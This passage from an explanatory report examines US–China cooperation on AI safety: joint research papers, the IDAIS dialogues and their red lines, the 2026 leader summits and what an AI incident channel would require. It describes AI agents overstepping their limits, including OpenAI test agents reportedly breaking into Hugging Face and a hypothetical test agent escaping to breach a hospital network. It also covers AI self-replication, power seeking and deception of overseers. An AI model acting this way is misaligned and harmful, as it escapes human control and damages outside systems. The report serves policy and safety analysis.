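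*SafeAgentBench*, first posted in December 2024 and revised in 2025, tests whether agents that control household robots recognise dangerous instructions. Zhen Xiang of the University of Georgia wrote it with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. They created 750 tasks in a simulated home, covering ten kinds of hazard, and tested nine agent designs on them. Even the most cautious design rejected only 10% of the hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed. Replacing the language model behind an agent made little difference. A real robot might fail to complete many of these tasks, so the test is a better measure of whether an agent recognises danger than of how much harm it would cause.

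How Wei and Xiang came to work with the Shanghai teams is less clear. Neither paper has an obvious link to a dialogue or a shared employer. Jing Shao of Shanghai AI Laboratory is an author of both and contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, but the papers predate that conference, so they cannot have resulted from it.

### More experiments, but more prominent agendas

Joint experiments probably outnumber joint agendas by a wide margin. There have been fewer than 20 joint agendas since 2023, counting the Singapore, *Science* and WDTA documents, the two editions of the International AI Safety Report and the IDAIS statements. There may have been very roughly 190 US–China safety papers in 2021 alone. Some of those would be surveys or theory, but even if only a small fraction were experiments, they would outnumber the agendas.

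The agendas get more attention because they have famous authors and are presented as international cooperation, while a paper on robot safety with one author in Georgia usually appears as an ordinary conference paper. China Focus's account of the two research communities' joint work consists almost entirely of dialogues, statements, a glossary and policy reports. An essay about governance would naturally choose these, so its omission of experiments is not evidence that there were none.

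*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) is one of the most specific joint papers on loss of human control. Its authors include Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research, a safety group in California, and researchers at Fudan, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. They start from a limit that IDAIS participants proposed in 2024: no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and help. They describe what a company should do if AI agents take over much of its AI research. For example, it should be able to detect an agent using its computers for an unauthorised training run.

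Fynn Heide and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which convenes IDAIS, co-wrote this paper, so people from the dialogue helped turn one of its statements into more detailed proposals. Nobody has yet reported a joint Chinese-American experiment that tests those proposals inside a company.

Such an experiment would require much more trust than the three technical papers did. Those papers used simulations and models that were already available, so neither side had to reveal secrets. Testing whether a company can detect a rogue training run would mean letting outsiders see its computers, security and unreleased models. According to China Focus, Western researchers may also doubt whether a Chinese colleague at a state-linked institute is giving an independent opinion, and this doubt limits the projects they are willing to attempt.

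## What have unofficial expert dialogues achieved?

Experts from the two countries have tried to build trust through Track 2 dialogues. IDAIS brings scientists together to publish joint recommendations, while the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS covers international security and is mostly private. Both have continued through several years of poor relations between the governments. It is much harder to establish whether they have changed what any government or company does.

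### How a Track 2 dialogue works

Think tanks, universities and charities usually convene these dialogues, and foundations often pay for them. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to an essay in China Focus. The essay contrasts this with climate cooperation between the two countries, which relied on political leaders and shrank when they withdrew support.

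FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in California, ran the first IDAIS meeting with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). The Safe AI Forum has hosted each later meeting with a different partner. Its partners in China included BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, both government-backed, so an unofficial dialogue can still depend on the government's goodwill.

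Convenors want experts whom officials will listen to. Former officials are particularly useful. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. People from public bodies sometimes sign too, as Wei Kai of CAICT did in Shanghai.

Many Track 2 meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS and a participant in such talks, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that researchers need to disagree openly without worrying that their employers will suffer or that future travel will become harder. The drawback of confidentiality is that outsiders see the final text and signatures but not who objected to what.

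IDAIS participants usually hold discussions, write a statement of their conclusions, and then present it to people with more power. In Beijing, they spent the first day on discussion and met senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. The chief executives included Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Every signatory must accept everything in a statement, which favours broad wording.

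The organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but no equivalent meetings with American ones. The China Focus essay says that IDAIS participants are the same people who advise their governments. That is true of Xue Lan, but the essay also says that Americans in Track 2 dialogues and those who brief Congress work in largely separate professional circles. If so, IDAIS probably has better access to government in Beijing than in Washington.

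### The five IDAIS sessions

The table lists, by institution, some of the people who attended each session or signed its statement. It draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Session | Date | From Chinese institutions | From American institutions | Partners |
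|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park | October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng | Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Fu Ying, Xue Lan | Russell, Song, Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Safe AI Forum, BAAI |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Fu, Xue | Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Sam Bowman | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute |
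| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Yao, Fu, Xue, Zhou Bowen | Russell, Hadfield, Bowman, Tegmark | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Yao, Zhang | Russell | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both work in Canada, have also played prominent roles. Tsinghua University counted five sessions by June 2026, and the latest seems to be the one in London.

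#### Ditchley Park: registration and shutdown

The first statement, IDAIS (2023), asked governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers. It also proposed "red lines" and would require every copy of a system that crossed one to be shut down immediately. That would not be practical for an open-weight model, since nobody controls all the downloaded copies.

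#### Beijing: five red lines

The Ditchley statement did not say what the red lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing session, listed five:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system should not be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people explicitly approve and help. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
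- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

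The rule on deception supports the others, because a test for dangerous abilities is of little use if the model can hide them. Three of the lines restrict what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. A developer would therefore have to show that a model could not launch a damaging cyberattack, which is much harder than showing that it had not launched one during testing. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" also leave a lot to interpretation. For example, a good search engine gives a weapons designer some help, and the statement sets no limit on how much is acceptable.

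To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted governments to register large training runs and developers to prove that their systems would not cross them. An international audit would judge whether each country's rules met common standards, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Few governments would readily accept such an audit.

#### Venice: warning thresholds and verification

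IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds to make the red lines more practical. These are levels of capability at which a model might be getting close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case before deployment, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before any further training.

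The Venice statement also called for research into ways for one country to verify another's claims about safety. Possible methods include audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The statement called on governments to keep cooperation on AI safety separate from their competition over capabilities.

#### Shanghai: deception

In Shanghai, the signatories argued that the danger had become more immediate. They wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. The request for verifiable red lines combined the main ideas from the Beijing and Venice dialogues.

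#### London: misuse by non-state actors

The London statement focused on people who misuse AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in English and Chinese. The statement predicts that non-state actors with very limited resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (by April 2027), and that biological misuse will follow more slowly.

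The statement's recommendations are the most detailed of the series. It recommends that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay, and that they write this into a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". People who defend computer systems would get early access to new models so that they can fix weaknesses first. The statement also recommends that developers of open-weight models work on removing dangerous biological knowledge from training data, and that governments require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. It gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

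### Brookings, Tsinghua and the meaning of words

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has brought together delegations totaling nearly 40 experts. Its discussions are less public, but Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, describes in general terms what Chinese and American experts discuss in Track 2 meetings. The subjects include loss of control, cyber threats, biological risks and confidence-building measures, steps that make each side's intentions clearer to the other. She worries that a government could mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack.

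The dialogue's most tangible product is the glossary, which the two institutions published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. China Focus calls the glossary's definitions of "frontier model" and "autonomous capability" more precise than those either government uses, but does not present the definitions side by side.

The London statement shows why such a glossary might be useful, because its two versions define "non-state actors" differently. The English footnote includes individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The official Chinese translation defines them as groups or individuals without government authorisation.

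If a government hired a private company to break into another country's power grid, the company would appear to fit the English definition because it is a non-governmental entity, but it would not fit the Chinese one because it has its government's authorisation. Two governments could therefore sign a promise to act against non-state hackers and then disagree about whether it covered this company. This is a serious problem in a field where states often use contractors.

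The difference may only be a loose translation. The same document contains others. In the English text, trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at risk, while in the Chinese text the figures are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A parallel glossary cannot prevent such slips, but it gives translators and negotiators an agreed reference for what each side means.

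### The Safe AI Forum's visits and the talks before the September summit

Some of the exchanges in 2026 were smaller. On 10 March, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how each country regulates frontier AI and discuss international coordination. The same month, Fynn Heide, who runs the Forum, led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a safety seminar with Yao and others. Heide had earlier co-written a guide to organising such events, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which covers their risks as well as their benefits.

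Comparing existing rules is less ambitious than writing a joint statement, but it may teach participants more about what is feasible. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong, who works on AI governance at Fudan, as saying in May that exchanges on testing and incidents must be mutual, and that China would not accept frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

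Olcott, Leahy and colleagues reported for the Financial Times that Chinese think tanks and technology companies had taken part in informal talks with American counterparts before Presidents Trump and Xi met on 24 September. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the Carnegie Endowment and some employees of leading AI companies were involved, but the companies had held no formal talks with each other about risk.

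Participants said they shared a fear that very powerful systems could escape human control. They thought agreement was possible on common safety evaluations, ways to disclose malicious use, and official channels for early warnings when a model behaves unexpectedly. One participant sent the Trump administration a proposal along these lines, but a week before the summit, people familiar with the matter saw no sign that it had gained support.

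#### The reaction to Amodei's essay

Shortly before the summit, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on leading American laboratories to slow down. Olcott and colleagues report that he wanted any slowdown to come with measures to keep the United States ahead of China, including limits on China's access to advanced chips and action against Chinese companies that distil American models.

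There is a reasonable argument for linking an American lead in AI to safety. If American companies slow down alone, Chinese competitors may catch up, and there is no reliable way to check whether those competitors are slowing down too. A lead would give American companies time to work on safety without relying on a promise from Beijing. Amodei did not reject cooperation either. The news agency ANI lists global cooperation as one of the three steps in his essay, alongside outside evaluators inside AI companies and industry coordination on the pace of development.

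Xiao told the *Financial Times* that Chinese safety experts were worried and disappointed. They wanted to manage advanced risks with the United States, she said, but the essay suggested there was less room for this than they had expected. In her view, tying the issue to national security makes cooperation harder. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, quoted an unnamed expert who called Amodei's motives mainly commercial. Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but that does not make his argument wrong.

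Xiao's objection is strongest on incentives, because Chinese experts who want their government to accept limits on AI have a weaker case if the limits are part of an American plan to stay ahead. But she was describing an impression, and Olcott and colleagues do not report that any talks ended because of the essay. Xiao had already written, in an article published on 3 September, before the essay, that opportunities for direct contact had become increasingly limited.

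In Venice, IDAIS proposed research on verification. If each country could confirm that the other had slowed down, American companies would have less need to keep a lead as insurance, and Chinese companies would have less reason to see a slowdown as a trap.

### Have the dialogues influenced policy?

There appears to be no documented case of a government or company adopting an IDAIS proposal as its own rule. The clearest influence is on other researchers. The 2025 paper on minimum safeguards for AI systems that do AI research started from the Beijing limit on self-improvement, although several of its authors worked for the Safe AI Forum.

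Officials have at least listened to the experts. The organisers say that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, and the Financial Times article *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* treated the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. However, expressing enthusiasm doesn't commit the officials to act, and the report of it comes from the organisers, who wanted the meeting to succeed.

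International organisations have also cited these dialogues. The World Economic Forum (2025) pointed to the Beijing statement, without adopting it, when it discussed red lines against self-replication, hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency ITU, makes the stronger claim that Track 2 statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing "have informed" official negotiations. The passage does not specify which negotiations or what changed, so the claim is hard to test.

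Similar wording is even weaker evidence of influence. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control, which resembles IDAIS's wording. But in July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, had already compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and warned of risks beyond human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes his remarks in its collection of Chinese statements.

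Chinese leaders also have other advisers. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned in July about losing control of self-improving AI systems, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. He did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements.

Xi may not mean the same thing by control as AI safety researchers do. DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that his speech shows concern about alignment as those researchers understand it. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to use a wider idea of control, which includes preserving human judgement and power. If a judge accepted every recommendation from an obedient AI system, control would have failed in this wider sense, even though the system had neither deceived anyone nor escaped.

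The London statement is a more recent case. About a month after the session, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the planned official talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors. This aim closely matches a concern in the statement, but both may have been responses to the same rapid advance in models' hacking abilities. The two countries' best-known official agreement on AI risk, that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, does not match any of the five red lines from Beijing.

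Confidentiality makes the question harder to settle. An official may take an idea from a private meeting and never say where it came from, so the dialogues could have had more influence than the public record shows. An official's account of how a particular rule came about, or a company policy that cites an IDAIS red line, would be much better evidence of influence than a speech that uses similar wording.

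### Participants, state influence and enforcement

IDAIS signatories are not representative of either country's AI researchers. Of the 24 people who signed the Beijing statement, 13 were based in China, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research. About five worked for American organisations, none of which was a frontier developer. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek signed any of the first four statements.

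The convenors do not claim to represent everyone. They say they want to bring senior scientists together, build a shared understanding of the risks and inform governments. These are reasonable aims, but calling the result a "consensus statement" could lead readers to think that the whole field agrees. Some of the praise for IDAIS also comes from a magazine connected to it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to a scientists' conference that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice session, publishes Noema.

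The views of senior Chinese scientists may be a particularly poor guide to those of Chinese companies. Executives and investors told Olcott and colleagues that Chinese AI companies rarely discuss catastrophic risk seriously. One executive said these companies generally assume that an American company will build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) first and will have to deal with the ethical questions. Xiao sees more interest, citing recent public comments on safety by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai. Such comments are encouraging but reveal little about how a company tests its models.

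A second worry is that Chinese participants cannot contradict their government. The published statements from Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London do not discuss state surveillance or censorship, though these subjects are some distance from the catastrophic risks that IDAIS was set up to address. However, Yao and Zhang signed the London statement, which says that delays are especially important for frontier open-weight models because nobody can undo their release. Several leading Chinese companies depend on publishing such models, so the two were not simply defending Chinese industry.

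Participants' closeness to the state also has a practical advantage. The Beijing and Shanghai sessions would probably not have reached senior Chinese officials without well-connected local partners. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments have the power to act. A dialogue that excluded everyone with official connections might be more independent, but would find it harder to close that gap.

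The statements are not binding. The convenors know this, and many of their proposals are requests for governments to create audits, thresholds and laws. Without those, it is unclear what happens when a system crosses a red line. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xiao notes that a Chinese open-source model from Z.ai reportedly helped contain the incident. Whether the agents crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on what counts as harm equivalent to serious financial losses, and IDAIS has no power to investigate or to make OpenAI respond.

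## What have the two governments agreed on AI, and what part do researchers play?

Since 2023, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Most of these agreements are only a sentence or two long. By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have published rules for carrying them out.

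### From Bletchley Park to Lima, 2023–2024

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, backed a plan to test new models before release.

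Presidents Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but in their accounts of it the Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. No second round followed under Biden.

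The two governments did support each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations that year, though neither resolution was binding.

Biden and Xi reached a more specific agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The agreement covers only the decision itself, so it would still be met if a president ordered a nuclear strike because an AI system had wrongly detected approaching missiles.

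The two countries disagreed again in February 2025, when China signed the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris and the United States, by then under President Trump, refused.

### The 2026 summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI talks. Former American officials argue that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably see this too, so they may be careful about what they disclose.

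The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in New York shortly before the September summit, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese financial news report. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that follow-up work would continue under the same trade mechanism.

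This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leadership and regular meetings. It also makes officials who spend most of their time on tariffs responsible for AI safety, and a trade dispute could interrupt the dialogue. On 6 November, Bessent and the US Trade Representative held a video call with He. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) mentions Chinese complaints about American trade restrictions but not AI.

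After the Washington summit in late September, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards at the summit and Trump as resisting curbs. The agreement set no limits on AI development, so neither leader had to change position.

#### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"

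*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical but name the subject differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The next exchange was scheduled "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text.

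The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text does not use the term. Beijing may have accepted the term as the American name for the dialogue without adopting it.

The choice of name could affect what the channel covers. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas researchers usually use it to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Under the researchers' definition, an ordinary AI agent that broke into a bank would not be an "SI incident". A short list of the systems and events the channel covers would solve this problem.

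### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, who gave a speech on 10 November, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. That would go further than the September text, which mentions only an exchange of views.

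The Chinese account is more general. Xi called for communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the Chinese readout also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its account when that report appeared.

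#### Bessent's account of military AI

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, he added that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself.

These are two different rules. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle without human approval would break the first but might not break the second, because one attack on a vehicle is hardly a major operation. Bessent did not say whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz.

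VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Bessent's account may be accurate, since leaders often say more in private than they publish. But the evidence for the Lima agreement is stronger, because both governments put the same commitment in writing.

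Trump's own description was also vague. He told NBC News that he and Xi thought it would be good to have some framework for AI, at least a minimal one. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (B.T., *Trump*, 2026, citing Reuters). He was talking about AI in general, but the remark makes it less likely that the two leaders settled what counts as a military decision. At the APEC summit, he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

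### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the next session of the dialogue took place. Before the summit, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that it would probably be held in Shenzhen around the time of APEC. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the date as 27 November and that preparations were under way within the trade mechanism.

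There appears to be no public report that a session took place on 27 November, and no list of attendees. Earlier, on 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would take part. The ministry referred the reporter to the department responsible, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

The two governments usually announce such meetings. Their agricultural trade group met on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) gives the dates of two military meetings that month, one on crisis communications and one on preventing dangerous encounters at sea. The lack of an announcement about the AI session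 is therefore some evidence that it was late, though it may have been held in private or produced little to announce. The governments could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

The incident channel also seems unfinished. According to the September texts, the two countries had agreed to establish it. By the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear.

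Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses, an AI dialogue that depends on the trade mechanism could end too.

### What an incident channel needs

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Setting up a secure line would be fairly easy. The two governments would also need the following, in roughly this order:

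1. Reporting by companies: a government cannot pass on an incident that it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The deadlines would have to be short. California's law gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which is much too slow for a warning.
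2. A threshold: the governments have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggests an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would probably produce many more messages.
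3. Technical staff: someone has to be on duty who can read a company's records and tell whether an agent is still active. Triolo thinks these people could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.
4. A message format: a warning should state what happened, when it started, which systems are involved, whether it has stopped and what the recipient should do. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents provides a model. It lists the facts that a country must supply, including the time, the location and the cause if known.
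5. Protection of secrets: companies will report less if a message could expose their models or their customers. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how it protects sensitive information.
6. A response: the recipient has to acknowledge the warning, act on it and report back. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries had a telephone line, but it was of no use that day.

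Different incidents might also need different procedures. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In her view, both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An engineer on duty could handle most of the others.

#### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills on a simulated hospital network. Because of a mistake in the setup, the agent can reach the internet. It finds a hospital group in Chengdu that runs the same booking software, breaks in and creates three accounts for itself. The booking system slows down, but no patient is hurt.

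The hospital's engineers see an intrusion from servers in the United States. They cannot tell whether it comes from a criminal, an American intelligence agency or a test that went wrong. Without an explanation, the Chinese government might treat it as a deliberate attack and retaliate.

With a working channel, the company stops the agent and tells the responsible American office within an hour or two. The office should warn China under Triolo's threshold, but under Chan's it might decide that a slow booking system is not serious enough. If the office sends a warning, it reports that an agent escaped from a test, gives the times and internet addresses involved, confirms that the agent has stopped and identifies the three accounts. The Chinese office acknowledges the warning, and the hospital closes the accounts.

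The hospital can then compare the message with its own records. If they match, China has some evidence that the intrusion was an accident, though not proof, because an intelligence agency could disguise an attack as a failed test. But if the intruder was still active hours after the company said it had stopped, Chinese officials would know the explanation was incomplete.

The two governments would also need to agree, before an incident, on when to disclose the software fault that the agent used. The hospital needs to know about the fault, or another intruder could use it. But American hospitals may have the same fault, and revealing it to a foreign government before they have fixed it creates a risk for them. The rule could perhaps allow a few days' delay while the software's maker prepares a fix.

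The case also assumes that the company notices quickly, which may be optimistic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but according to OpenAI's August technical report, the company did not learn that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by then. A useful channel would therefore have to let the victim's government call first and ask whether the intruder is an AI system from the other country.

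### Where researchers take part

Researchers can contribute to the official talks by advising delegations, defining terms, designing tests and working for the institutions that carry out an agreement.

Bessent and He are not AI specialists, so they presumably rely on others for technical advice, but neither government appears to have publicly named its technical advisers. Some researchers can give advice through posts they already hold, such as Xue Lan's role as a counsellor to China's State Council. Others offer advice in public. In October, Brookings held a discussion of how the dialogue could work in practice, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

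The incident channel is the official agreement that so far most closely matches a proposal from the unofficial talks. Before the September summit, participants had suggested official channels for early warnings about models behaving unexpectedly, and the governments then announced something similar. The talks may have influenced the agreement, but Bessent had already concentrated on the channel in his meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Hotlines are also an old idea, so he could have got the idea from many places.

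Researchers could probably help soonest by defining terms. Trump and Xi did not define "incident" or "human control", and officials can't apply either term until someone does. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary gives negotiators a starting point, but it would still need testing on particular cases, such as whether an AI agent that exceeds its instructions but does no damage has caused an incident.

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would need even more technical work. For example, officials might agree that a developer should test whether a model can break into a hospital network. Researchers would then have to decide how well the network is defended, how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. A model that fails with ten attempts may succeed with a thousand. If American and Chinese testers made these choices differently, they could not compare their results, even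 if both governments described the tests in the same words.

The two countries could agree on a test without sharing their models. Each could run the test on its own systems and exchange only the method, or the method and a summary of the results. This is coordination under the definitions used here, and it is much easier to arrange than joint testing, but neither side could check the other's results.

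Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks a more modest goal is the most realistic in the short term. He told VOA that the two countries should start by discussing how each sees the risks of AI and what each can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

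Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents. By that standard, the AI agreements would become more than summit announcements if they led to such institutions, which would need researchers on their permanent staff.

### Are the two national safety bodies counterparts?

CAISI, the American standards centre, and CnAISDA, the Chinese safety network, are the obvious candidates for this work, but they are less alike than their international roles suggest.

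| | CAISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department | A network of eight existing institutions, not a government agency |
| Staff | Works within the federal government | Drawn from universities, state-backed institutes and think tanks |
| Main role | Testing models and working with industry on standards | Representing China in talks with foreign safety institutes |
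| Power over companies | NIST does not regulate them | None of its own |

CAISI's experts can speak for a government office, within the limits their superiors set. A professor who represents CnAISDA may have good access to Chinese officials, but the network cannot commit a ministry to anything. CAISI is also an awkward partner because its job includes assessing "adversary" systems. If a Chinese institute told CAISI about a weakness in a Chinese model so that both could improve their tests, CAISI might also use the information to warn Americans against the model.

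CAISI and the CnAISDA members that test models could still reasonably exchange test methods, because methods contain less sensitive information than results. Each government would need to specify which institution represents it and whether researchers could share results without asking permission each time. China is not part of the international network of AI safety institutes that the United States helped launch in November 2024, so the two sides would need a separate arrangement or a third country willing to host them.

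CAISI and CnAISDA are much less suited to the incident channel, because neither can order a company to report or shut down an escaped agent. China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has far more power over AI companies than CnAISDA does, and no American federal agency has an equivalent role. For a case such as the hospital intrusion, the two countries' cybersecurity agencies might be a better match, because they already deal with network attacks. CAISI and the Chinese institutes could supply the AI researchers those agencies would need to help work out what an agent had done.

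## How have laws and security rules on both sides affected the ties?

Neither government bans joint AI research outright. An American professor and a colleague in Beijing can lawfully study a published model and write a paper about it together. But both governments control who may travel, which institutions may receive goods or money, and which technology may cross the border. A single project can fall under several of these rules.

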